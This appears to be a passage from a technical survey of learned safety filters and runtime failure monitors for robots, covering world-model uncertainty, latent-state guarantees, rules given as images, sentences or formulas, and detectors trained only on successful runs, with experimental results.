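The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a wooden tower. Only 90 of the 720 training runs were failures, and the runs did not include most of the ways a tower can fall. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded collapses, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

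### Unknown becomes unsafe

UNISafe changes the specification by adding transitions to the failure set when the data contain too little about them, even if they have never caused a failure. The unsafe set therefore depends on how much data the designer has collected. Recording more runs can shrink it even if the robot, the controller and the surroundings stay the same.

Treating the unknown as unsafe is similar to listing safe conditions, except that nobody has to write the list. UNISafe could reject a runway with unfamiliar paint even if nobody had thought of paint, provided that the paint changes the latent state and makes the networks disagree. As with SCOD and TaxiNet, however, unfamiliarity is not the same as danger, so the filter will reject some harmless unfamiliar inputs.

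Every action available to the robot may be uncertain, including the fallback. Seo and colleagues therefore have the robot halt and ask for help if the uncertainty of the fallback action also exceeds ε_u. In the Jenga test, the filter kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training data. Halting is sensible for an arm next to a table, but a drone in the air would need a different last resort.

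### When the networks agree and are wrong

Like the five versions of TaxiNet, the networks in UNISafe's ensemble can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that suddenly goes 50 percent faster in a slippery zone that was absent from all training runs. The networks' predictions of how far the car would move still agreed, but all were wrong. UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the limit until the car hit an obstacle.

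UNISafe had the opposite problem on a more complicated task, in which an arm moved a globe past a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model's timing, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they tested, but it kept classifying ordinary situations as unfamiliar, so the robot often stalled without finishing the task.

Cao and Bansal instead measure how wrong the world model has just been. After each step they compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder infers from the new observation. They use the recent errors to set a radius q, up to a fixed maximum, and then replace V with the lowest value within that distance of the next prediction:

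V̄ = min { V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q }

If the predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the prediction errors jumped, q grew, and the filter steered the robot away in time.

They also ran 480 tests on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the world model received images ten frames old (about two-thirds of a second), the best of the older filters rescued only half as many runs as the new one. But the new filter becomes more cautious only after it detects an error, so a bag that moves normally until it tears would give it very little warning.

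The original calculation can also miss rare failures because the equation for V takes an average. Suppose an action leads to a value of +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time. The average is +0.8, well above the threshold, so the filter allows an action that fails one time in ten. UNISafe might not flag the action either, since the networks may agree on those odds.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the average with the worst plausible outcome. In its example, a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, and the same movement may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is underneath. The method considers predictions within a certain distance of the model's own, uses conformal prediction to set that distance, and excludes predictions that lead to unfamiliar latent states. The filter then plans against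 the worst of those that remain. On a real arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. However, if the set of plausible outcomes is too wide, almost any action will seem dangerous.

### What the latent state leaves out

All these filters work from the latent state, so they can't tell a safe situation from a dangerous one if the latent state doesn't capture the difference. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways safety information can be missing. In an estimation gap, the observation doesn't show whether the robot is failing right now, as with the pan of wax. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it happens, but earlier observations give no warning of it, as with the opaque bottle.

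The estimation gap led a filter trained only on colour images to leave the pan of wax on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, while one with an infrared camera lifted it every time. In an example the researchers examined, the colour-only filter's world model, as well as misjudging the temperature, wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, so the fallback had little basis for lifting it.

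Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, apparently because the extra training helped the model learn that lifting cools the wax. But colour images contain little information about the temperature, so the filter couldn't time the lift well. On a brightness scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, it lifted the pan at 0.52 on average (standard deviation 0.21), compared with 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07) for the filter with the infrared camera.

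### When a guarantee carries over to the robot

Even a perfect proof about the latent state may be worthless for the physical robot. In October 2026, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, worked out when such a proof carries over. They start with a system that has one visible variable, x₁, and one that the encoder discards, x₂. It helps to think of x₁ as a heater setting and x₂ as a hidden temperature. With the setting left alone, the temperature changes at the rate

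ẋ₂ = x₁ − a x₂

where a is the cooling rate. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 x₂, and the system is unsafe when h is negative. The filter knows only x₁ and computes its safety value as 1 − x₁.

If the setting stays at 0.5, the filter's value stays at 0.5, which looks safe. The hidden temperature starts at 0.8 at most and moves towards 0.5/a:

| Cooling rate a | Highest hidden temperature | Lowest true safety |
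|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Zero or negative | no limit | no limit |

The latent model predicts x₁ perfectly in every row, so checking its prediction error would reveal nothing. When the cooling rate is negative, a safe run and an unsafe one can produce identical latent states and commands indefinitely, so a monitor that uses only those signals cannot tell the runs apart, however much history it stores.

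The proof of impossibility needs all three features of this example: the hidden variable never affects the latent state, it grows without limit, and true safety falls without limit as it grows. If the harm levels off, a sufficiently cautious guarantee is still possible. If the hidden variable stays bounded, the guarantee carries over with a margin:

true safety ≥ latent safety − D ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

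Different reachable states can share the current latent state, and D is the most that their true safety can fall below that of a reference state. D̄ is the largest value of D over all latent states. The other term covers errors in the latent dynamics, where γ is the largest error, L is how steeply the latent safety value can change, and α is how quickly the filter allows that value to fall towards zero. In the first row of the table, D is 0.4 and the latent value is 0.5, so the true safety is at least 0.1.

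As it stands, the last part of the formula only limits how unsafe the robot can become, because the lower bound is negative. To guarantee safety, the designer has to raise the filter's threshold by the whole margin and check that the filter can still enforce the raised threshold. The guarantee also requires that the latent safety value not exceed the true safety of the reference state.

The researchers then trained 60 small encoders for a cart that balances a pole on a track 4 m long. For half of them, the training also required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. On a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the ends, the median estimate of D̄ was 0.03 for these encoders and 0.80 for the others. With the required margin, the filter still had some room to operate for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to keep the position, but for none of the 29 usable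 encoders trained without that requirement. Prediction error would have been a poor way to choose between encoders, since on average it was slightly larger for the better ones.

However, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in these tests, so the ordinary ones were mostly safe even though Mootz and colleagues couldn't derive a useful guarantee for them. The estimates also come from samples of the true state, which was the encoders' input. It is still unclear whether designers can estimate the margin well enough for camera images, where the true state is usually unknown.

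### How much caution lost information causes

In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues measured the practical cost in the maze with a ball and a movable block. They compared three ways of giving a filter safety information. One trains a classifier on the planner's existing latent state. Another adds the safety labels to the training of the world model, so that the planner and the filter can share a latent state. The last leaves the world model alone and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions:

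| | Planner's latent state | Labels added to world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (%) | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| Safe actions refused (%) | 30 | 32 | 16 |
| Dangerous actions accepted (%) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Same, for dangers caused by the block (%) | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Reachable goals reached (%) | 39 | 32 | 72 |
| Runs ending in contact with a wall (%) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
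| Runs ending in contact with the block (%) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37 percent of runs and the block in 11 percent. The filter with the separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. With the other two filters, the ball hit walls less often, partly because they stopped it before it got far.

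A filter can meet its overall target and still perform poorly on one kind of danger. The filter that used the planner's latent state met the 2 percent target overall because most dangers came from walls, which it handled well, but it accepted 15 percent of the dangerous actions that involved the block. TaxiNet's monitor had the same problem with the yellow lines on the runway.

More surprisingly, adding safety labels to the world model helped very little. The jointly trained filter gave the right answer for both scenes in only 10 percent of the scene pairs that differed in the block's position, far fewer than the filter with the separate encoder. This result comes from one training run with one weighting of the two objectives, so a heavier weight on safety might have helped.

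Lost information also can't explain the whole difference in refusals. The researchers gave the same kind of classifier the full state, which leaves nothing out and includes the block's exact position. It still refused 26 percent of safe actions, compared with 30 percent for the planner's latent state and 16 percent for the separate encoder. The separate encoder probably also put the information in a form that was easier for the classifier to use. When the researchers allowed the filters to accept 20 percent of dangerous actions, all three refused about 4 percent of safe ones.

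The experiment covers one maze and one world model, so the percentages may be quite different on a real robot. The separate encoder is practical because a designer can add it without retraining the planner, but it can only recover what the robot's sensors record.

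## Changing the definition of unsafe after deployment

The labels used to train a safety filter fix what counts as failure, such as spilled sweets or contact with a wall. After deployment, the robot's surroundings may look different, for example if someone paints yellow lines on a runway. People may also want the robot to avoid something else even when everything looks the same. For example, a corner of the table that was off limits yesterday may be where today's rubbish should go. A new rule like this changes the failure set, so the same image can need a different label.

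Some changes to the definition of unsafe don't require recomputing the value V. Suppose roadworks reduce the usable runway for TaxiNet's aircraft from 10 m to 7 m on each side of the centreline. The distance left before failure drops by 3 m in every state, so V also drops by 3 m everywhere, and the new tube is the set of states where the old V is 3 m or less. But if a van parks halfway along the runway, the failure set changes shape and V must be recomputed.

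Researchers have trained filters and monitors that each cover many possible rules, so that a new rule does not require training a new filter or monitor. The user specifies the rule with a picture, a sentence or a formula.

### A picture of what to avoid

In *AnySafe*, the user supplies an image of the situation the robot should avoid. The world model's encoder turns it into a latent state z_c, and the filter treats every latent state z that is similar enough to z_c as a failure:

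failure set = {z : −sim(P(z), P(z_c)) ≤ δ}

Here sim is cosine similarity, as in RoboART's anomaly score, and δ sets how similar two states must be. P, the projector, is a small network that keeps only the features that matter for failure. The researchers train it on pairs of images with a similarity score for each pair. In their simulated car test, the score depends only on the distance between the car's positions in the two images, so the projector learns to ignore the car's heading.

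The filter learns to handle different rules by training on many of them. The training algorithm repeatedly picks a random image from the world model's data, treats it as the thing to avoid, and updates a value function V(z; z_c), where z is the latent state being evaluated and z_c is the latent state of the image to avoid. In operation, the filter overrides actions as the original latent safety filter does, with δ as the threshold on V.

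The threshold δ comes from conformal calibration on pairs of images that people consider to show the same failure. A designer can change δ without retraining the filter because subtracting a constant from the failure margin subtracts the same constant from V, which is also why the narrower runway needed no new calculation. The proof assumes that training has found the exact value function.

The first test used a simulated car in a 3 m square arena, with 50 constraint images. Each image marked a circle of radius 0.5 m that the car had to avoid.

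| Filter | Unsafe states missed (%) | Safe states flagged (%) | Runs kept safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position, any circle | 5.0 | 2.3 | 98.8 |
| Images, one fixed circle | 4.1 | 2.9 | 90.8 |
| AnySafe | 8.2 | 3.4 | 92.4 |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0 | 0.9 | 83.6 |

(The paper gives recall and false positive rates without saying which class is positive. Its precision figures imply that about 78 percent of states are positive, rising to 91 percent for a smaller circle, so "positive" must mean safe.)

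AnySafe kept the car safe about as often as the filter for one fixed circle, but the researchers tested that filter only on its own circle. Without the projector, AnySafe missed almost half of the unsafe states, so the world model's similarity measure alone did not identify danger reliably.

The calibration was meant to recognise 99.5 percent of matching pairs, but the filter missed 8.2 percent of unsafe states. Both can be true because the calibration covers only the similarity measure, not the value function that predicts where the car will go. The filter that used the car's true position also missed 5 percent of unsafe states, so much of the error probably comes from approximating the value function.

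Users can also set how far the robot stays from the forbidden region. When positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m counted as matching in the calibration pairs, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. Despite these averages, the car entered the region in 8 to 12 percent of runs.

The researchers then tested a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. They replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions, and fewer than 2 percent of the resulting states were inside one. In another replayed sweep, the constraint image showed a place between two regions that each had its own fixed filter. AnySafe detected the danger, which the fixed filters missed.

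An image used to specify an unsafe condition always includes details the user didn't mean to specify. A photograph of chocolates beside a coffee stain, for example, also shows the brush, the arm and the tablecloth. The projector in this test learned from the positions of the objects being swept, so the filter would still treat that spot on the table as unsafe after someone had wiped up the coffee. The user can choose which location to avoid, but the designer has already chosen location as the feature that defines what is unsafe.

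### A sentence

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li et al., 2024) describes a system that lets people tell a wheeled robot in natural language which areas to avoid. An object detector finds the named object in the camera image, and the system marks the object's position on the floor as part of the failure set. The system then updates the value function, starting from the previous solution to save time.

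The wording greatly affected the size of the forbidden area. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" gave an area 0.83 times the size of the real one, while the vaguer "exercise station" gave one about four times too large, which covered most of the room.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, added a step in which a language model turns the sentence into a short form that a user can check before the robot moves. The form lists the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. "Be quiet around the bed", for example, could become a low speed limit near the bed, and the robot would break the rule only if it exceeded that limit there. The language model has instructions to ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous or conflicts with another. The filter then searches for safe movements by trying random variations over a short horizon, with no formal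 guarantee.

Both systems need a map of where things are. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead gives the sentence directly to a learned filter for a robot arm. The filter uses part of π0.5, a general robot policy that already accepts images and instructions. Adding the safety rule to π0.5's instructions would be simpler, but the policy may not follow it. In one example, even when instructed not to hit or grasp any object, it reached for a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

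Their filter works as follows:

1. The encoder from π0.5 takes two camera images, the arm's position and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". It produces 968 lists of 2,048 numbers, which the filter averages into one list.
2. A critic network estimates how safe the proposed action is under that sentence. If the estimate is high enough, the arm carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the filter tries random variations of the action, and in the stacking tasks also suggestions from a fallback policy. It picks the closest one to the original that the critic accepts.
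4. If the critic accepts none, the fallback policy takes over.

The researchers trained the critic and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which supplied the exact distances between the arm and the named objects. They then compared one filter for all sentences with a set of filters trained for one rule each. These are the results of the image-based versions in 50 scenes per task:

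| Task and measure | No filter | One filter per rule | One filter for all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit a named object (%) | 76 | 56 | 46 |
| Moving a block: task completed (%) | 100 | 54 | 40 |
| Wiping a table: hit a named object (%) | 84 | 58 | 72 |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed (%) | 62 | 6 | 6 |
| Stacking three blocks: grasped in the right order (%) | 0 | 74 | 80 |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed (%) | 0 | 34 | 52 |
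| Stacking four blocks: grasped in the right order (%) | 0 | 50 | 64 |
| Stacking four blocks: stack completed (%) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The stacking results are encouraging, because the controller without a filter always reached for the wrong block first. The wiping results are poor. The general filter prevented almost all cleaning, yet the arm still hit a named object in 36 of 50 runs, compared with 42 without a filter, a difference that chance could explain. Better vision alone would not fix this, since a version with the exact positions of all objects still had collisions in 48 percent of wiping runs.

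The filter responds to the sentence. In a separate test, the researchers drove the arm towards each of two objects when the sentence named only one. In the block-moving task, the arm hit the named object in 26 percent of runs and the unnamed one in 74 percent. With objects that were new to the filter, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so the filter barely distinguished the named object from the unnamed one.

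The version of the filter that produced these results is also too slow. The simulated arm receives a command 20 times a second, which leaves 50 ms for each decision. Encoding the images and sentence takes about 42 ms, and switching straight to the fallback policy brings the total to 43 ms. Trying 200 variations and choosing among them instead brings the total to about 220 ms, more than four times the limit. The simulator paused until the filter finished, which a real arm can't do. In the block tasks, one command can move the gripper up to 5 cm, so an arm that kept repeating its last command could travel about 22 cm before the filter finished.

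Switching straight to the fallback policy fits the time budget and gave similar collision rates, 44 percent when moving a block and 66 percent when wiping. Performance suffered in the stacking tasks, where the arm completed only 33 percent of three-block stacks and followed the right order in 36 percent of four-block runs. A real robot may take longer than 43 ms, because the researchers ran their evaluations on a data-centre graphics card.

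### A formula about the last few seconds

Some rules concern duration or order, which a single image can't show. An operator may want to know whether a robot has stayed clear of pedestrians for the last few steps, and may later ask about a different period or add a speed limit. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train one monitor that can check a family of such rules.

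The family starts from a few conditions, each with a margin that is zero or positive when the condition holds. For example, if a robot must stay at least 1 m from pedestrians, the margin is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus 1 m. An atom applies one time window to one condition, either "throughout the last K steps" or "at some point in the last K steps". The value of a "throughout" atom is the smallest margin in the window, and the value of an "at some point" atom is the largest. Users can join atoms with "and", which takes the smaller value, or with "or", which takes the larger.

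The monitor's network predicts a list of the values of all the atoms from recent images. Hoxha and colleagues call this list the semantic basis. With seven conditions, two kinds of window and five window lengths, it has 70 numbers. Storing every condition's margin for each of the 17 time steps in the longest window would take 119 numbers.

The basis provably contains the least information needed to evaluate every rule in the family, as long as formulas combine the numbers only in ways that never amplify an error or reverse its direction. Every atom is a rule in the family, so any representation that can evaluate all the rules must at least determine every atom.

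For example, the rule might be "stay clear throughout the last four steps", and the robot's distances from the nearest pedestrian, from four steps ago until now, might be 3.0, 2.6, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.6 m. The margins above 1 m are 2.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 m, and the rule's true value is the smallest of these, 0.4. The monitor has only images and might predict 0.7. Calibration on held-out runs is used to set a deduction for possible overestimates. With a deduction of 0.39, the lower bound is 0.31, which is positive, so the monitor certifies that the robot stayed clear. If the prediction were 0.3, the bound would be −0.09 and the monitor would report uncertainty.

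The rule can also require that the robot "reached the goal at some point in the last eight steps". The bound for the combined rule is the smaller of the two atoms' bounds, so if neither of those is too high, the combined bound isn't either. One calibration can therefore cover every rule in the family at once. In the experiments, however, the researchers used a separate deduction for each rule, recalculated from stored errors. This needs no new data and usually gives tighter bounds, but each deduction certifies only its own rule.

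The semantic-basis monitor was compared with a simpler one that predicts only the seven current margins and stores its past predictions. The simpler monitor can evaluate any window length, but it has to allow for an error at every step in the window. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, both monitors certified about 99 percent of time steps when a rule about clearance ahead covered one step. When the rule covered 16 steps, the semantic-basis monitor certified 87 percent and the simpler one 60 percent. The robot almost never broke this rule in the tests, so these figures mostly show how often the monitors failed to certify steps where the robot followed the rule, not how well they detect violations.

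A test on recorded traffic from Waymo, the driverless-car company, is more informative about violations. One rule held at 96 percent of time steps, and the semantic-basis monitor certified 85 percent of all steps, but it certified 32 percent of the steps at which the rule was broken. This is consistent with its 90 percent guarantee, because the guarantee is an average over all steps and only 4 percent of steps were violations. With a stricter calibration that covers every moment of a run, the monitor gave no false certificates but certified only 52 percent of steps. The images were small overhead drawings made from the recorded traffic, not camera pictures, so the test gives little evidence of how the monitor would handle glare or rain.

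These formulas also establish only whether a rule has held so far, whereas the tube and the latent safety filters predict whether the robot is heading for failure. An operator could treat a shrinking margin as a warning, but the monitor doesn't supply a fallback action.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that lets users build formulas from reference images, such as "reach something like this picture, then something like that one". On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor got the order of the stages right in four out of five episodes. In the fifth, the encoder represented different stages similarly, so the monitor could not distinguish them.

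### When the new rule concerns something absent from training

The three approaches ask different things of the people involved and give different assurances:

| | Picture (AnySafe) | Sentence (Tabbara and colleagues) | Formula (Hoxha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | an image of the situation to avoid | the name of an object to avoid or grasp | conditions and time windows |
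| The designer supplies | similarity scores for pairs of images | a way to compute failure, here from simulated distances | true margins for every condition in recorded runs |
| Likely misreading | the filter matches a feature the user didn't mean | the name is vague or fits nothing in the scene | the window or condition doesn't express what the user wanted |
| Guarantee | average recall on matching pairs of images | none | a lower bound on how well the rule has held |

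None of these methods can handle every new rule. AnySafe assumes that the constraint image resembles those in the world model's training data. If that data contained no puddles, the encoder may give wet and dry floors the same latent state. The projector can't restore the difference because it works only from the latent state, as the proof by Mootz and colleagues implies. The filter would still accept a picture of a puddle and produce a value for it, so the user might believe the robot was avoiding puddles when it wasn't. A designer could reduce this risk by checking whether the constraint image resembles the training data before accepting it.

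An instruction written as a sentence can also fail without warning. Tabbara and colleagues instructed their filter to guide the arm to a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only cylinders in the colours named. The arm grasped the blocks in the right order in 64 percent of runs, apparently by relying on colour. The user may have wanted this, but the filter did not report that the instruction didn't match the scene. Feng and colleagues' language model can at least generate a question about an unclear sentence, although it may not have information about what is in the room.

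Adding a new kind of rule is harder than adding a new object. Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter only to avoid or approach objects, so a rule such as "don't spill the milk" would require new training and some way to recognise a spill. They tested whether vision-language models could recognise failures without a hand-written formula, using 250 images of failures and 250 of safe situations. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56 percent of the failures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the safe images. Another model detected 86 percent of the failures but wrongly flagged 64 percent of the safe images. A filter trained on such unreliable labels would overlook many failures or often stop the robot unnecessarily.

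With formulas, the limit is at least obvious, because an operator can't write a rule about wet floors if the monitor has no condition for them. Adding that condition requires collecting images labeled with the floor's true state, retraining the network and calibrating it again. A missing window length is less serious. The semantic basis in the tests had windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, so it couldn't evaluate "clear throughout the last three steps" exactly. An operator could use the four-step window instead, because a robot that has stayed clear for four steps has also stayed clear for three.

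## Monitors trained without examples of failure

Most of the monitors described so far need someone to specify what failure looks like, using a failure set, labelled images or a sentence naming an object. These specifications cover only the failures their author thought of. *RoboMATCH* (2026) describes a robot packing objects into a cardboard box while a monitor checked how close the robot's fingers were to the box and how a shoe moved up and down. The box visibly shifted as the empty hand moved away, but the monitor raised no alarm because none of its rules covered the box's position.

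A longer list of failures might not help much. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show six ways one policy failed at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted in one of three ways, or never left the table. The researchers argue that collecting examples of every such failure is expensive and often infeasible, and that a classifier trained on some failures may miss others. Successful runs are easier to get, because many robot arms learn by imitating recordings of people doing the task correctly. A monitor can learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a new run differs from them.

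Research on these monitors usually counts whole runs instead of images. Recall is then the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm at some point, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so random guessing gets 50 percent.

### From camera images to one score

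Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, first turns each moment of a run into a single number that should be high when something is going wrong. The number can depend on the policy's input, which combines compressed camera images with readings such as joint angles, or on its output, the next few movements it plans. They compared nine such scores, including one for how jerky the planned movements are. The score that did best most often, logpZO, uses only the input O:

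1. Take inputs O from successful demonstrations and mix each with random noise Z, giving O + s(Z − O), where s is between 0 and 1.
2. Train a network f to output the difference Z − O from the mixture and s.
3. During a run, give the network the current input without any noise and compute Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
4. The score is the squared length of Ẑ.

Xu and colleagues explain that Ẑ should look like ordinary random noise when the input is familiar. The score probably works for a simpler reason, which is that the network makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. If the noise is paired with inputs at random, an unmixed input contains no information about Z, whose average is zero. The network's best output is then −O, which makes Ẑ zero, and the network gets close to this output on familiar inputs. Either way, a high score means the input is unlike those in successful runs.

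### A threshold that changes during the run

A score that is normal while the gripper closes may be suspicious while the arm is still reaching. FAIL-Detect therefore sets a different threshold for each time step, using conformal prediction on successful runs of the policy:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h · w(t)

The designer uses one group of runs to compute the average score μ(t) and a width w(t), which can be larger when scores normally vary more. For each run in a second group, the designer finds the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average, in units of w(t). With 99 runs in the second group and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, h is the 95th smallest of these amounts. A new successful run then has at most a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold at any point during the run, if it is exchangeable with the calibration runs. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms but not missed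 failures.

### A bumped camera and a crumpled towel

With the best score for each setting, FAIL-Detect averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real two-armed robots. A designer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best, so accuracy in practice would be somewhat lower. With logpZO, alarms in failed runs came on average before a successful run would have ended. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the score rose sharply as the nut slipped from the gripper or the arms dropped a hammer, so the monitor detected these failures as they happened rather than predicting them.

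The researchers simulated a bumped camera by raising it 10 cm partway through each run. The policy's success rate fell from 85 to 63 percent when passing a hammer between two arms, and from 77 to 53 percent when assembling a tool frame. They report that thresholds fitted to ordinary runs still identified failures well.

The monitors did worse when the real robots' starting conditions changed. In one test, the robots had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, next to a blue spatula that had never appeared in training. They still succeeded in 58 percent of the runs. But with thresholds set from ordinary runs, most of the scores triggered alarms in most of the runs, including many successful ones.

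Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting. They had only 13 runs for setting the width of the band, which supports a false alarm limit of about 7 percent at best, not 5 percent. This fix also cannot be used for an environment that nobody has visited. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the successful runs were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a factory, but it changes the definition of failure after the monitor's mistakes are known.

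### Changing plans and stalled tasks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which uses a separate detector for each of two signs of failure. Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes both.

The first detector, STAC, checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, executes 8 and then plans again. The last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, since a policy may be equally willing to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. STAC instead samples many plans at both times and measures the distance D between the two distributions. If half of the plans go left both times, D is close to zero. The detector adds up these distances over the run:

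score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

An alarm follows when the total exceeds the level that 95 percent of successful calibration runs stayed below.

A robot can also fail while its plans remain consistent, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's second detector uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model needs the video. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, received only one image in a box-closing test, it classified every run as a failure. With video, it took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia considers this delay acceptable for a stalled robot, but not for an erratic one that might hit something.

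In that simulated test, two mobile arms had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91 percent of ordinary runs and 41 percent of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. STAC caught 99 percent of the failures and raised false alarms in 6 percent of the successes. In tests where most failures were due to lack of progress, STAC caught only 44 percent of failures. Adding the vision-language model increased this to 93 percent, but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

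STAC has done much worse with other policies. In Xu and colleagues' nut task, its alarms came at step 352 on average, although a successful run takes only about 151 steps. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) explains that a running total keeps growing, so a failed run may cross the threshold mainly because it lasts longer. A time-varying threshold brought STAC's average alarm forward to step 119 but reduced its accuracy on some other tasks.

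Judging progress from images has worked better. *FRAMES* (2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that uses images from several cameras over time. It caught 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successes. Both missed failures were grasps that it classified as still in progress after the movement had ended.

### Unfamiliar scenes that the robot can handle

The towel results show the main weakness of training a monitor only on successful runs. The robot may handle a scene well even if none of those runs contained it. In Agia's box test, three detectors that measured the novelty of images raised false alarms in every successful run with an unfamiliar box, while STAC did so in only 7 percent of them.

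*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) argues that a monitor should predict whether the robot will fail its task, regardless of how unusual the scene looks. If a policy copes with a new background, handing control to a person interrupts it needlessly. The policy may also fail in a familiar scene because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small errors build up. Using novelty to label inputs unsafe can therefore cause both false alarms and missed failures, as it did for TaxiNet.

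Their monitor looks at how the policy arrives at a decision. The policy starts from random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps to increase a learned quantity E, called energy, until they form a plan. Training on demonstrations also determines how much energy the policy should still have to gain at each point along the way. The monitor measures how far the actual gain departs from this:

U = average over steps k of | (E_final − E_k) / d² − C(τ_k) |

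Here d is the distance from the random start to the final plan, τ_k is how far along that path the plan is at step k, and C is the expected remaining gain. The monitor raises an alarm when U stays above a threshold for several decisions in a row.

The researchers tested this in simulation under ordinary conditions and seven kinds of change, such as new camera positions, lighting and object layouts. The comparison was with Diff-DAgger, an older method that adds noise to a finished plan and checks how well the policy can recover it:

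| Policy and monitor | Failures caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Failed run ranked as riskier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, Diff-DAgger | 61.3 | 10.2 | 84.3 |
| EqC policy, Diff-DAgger | 72.8 | 8.8 | 88.9 |
| EqC policy, EqC monitor | 77.9 | 8.5 | 92.4 |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. The EqC monitor also raised alarms early enough to save 45.5 percent of the running time of failed runs.

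The monitor raised few false alarms across seven kinds of change, which suggests that it tolerates unfamiliar scenes. But most of the improvement in recall came with the new policy, before the researchers changed the monitor. They also chose the alarm threshold using 1,203 labelled runs that included failures and all seven kinds of change. Computing the score requires no failed runs, but these results don't show how well it would work with a threshold set before the environment changed. The comparison also doesn't include a monitor based purely on novelty.

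The alarms did identify useful moments for a person to take over. In a garment-folding task, an expert finished the job after each alarm, and the recordings became new training data. Training on twelve of these recoveries raised the robot's success rate from 30 to 98 percent. When a skilled human supervisor chose when to intervene instead, the same amount of data brought the rate to 55 percent.

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned movements are also uncertain. To detect unfamiliar observations, they train one network on successful runs to copy the outputs of another, fixed network. The copy becomes inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs. To measure uncertainty, they sample many plans and compute the entropy of these plans, which stays low if they form a few tight groups, such as "go left" and "go right".

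Averaged over five tasks, FIPER caught 91 percent of failures, with false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. Raising an alarm for either sign caught every failure but flagged 95 percent of successful runs. A more cautious threshold reduced FIPER's false alarms to 16 percent but also reduced the share of failures it caught to 72 percent. The conformal guarantee applies only to the more cautious threshold.

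Requiring both signs could make FIPER miss a failure that looks familiar throughout. In practice, failures in familiar settings had higher novelty scores on average than successes in unfamiliar ones. A robot that starts to fail probably soon reaches positions that no successful run contains, so novelty can still help detect failures in scenes that began normally.

### Learning from failed runs after all

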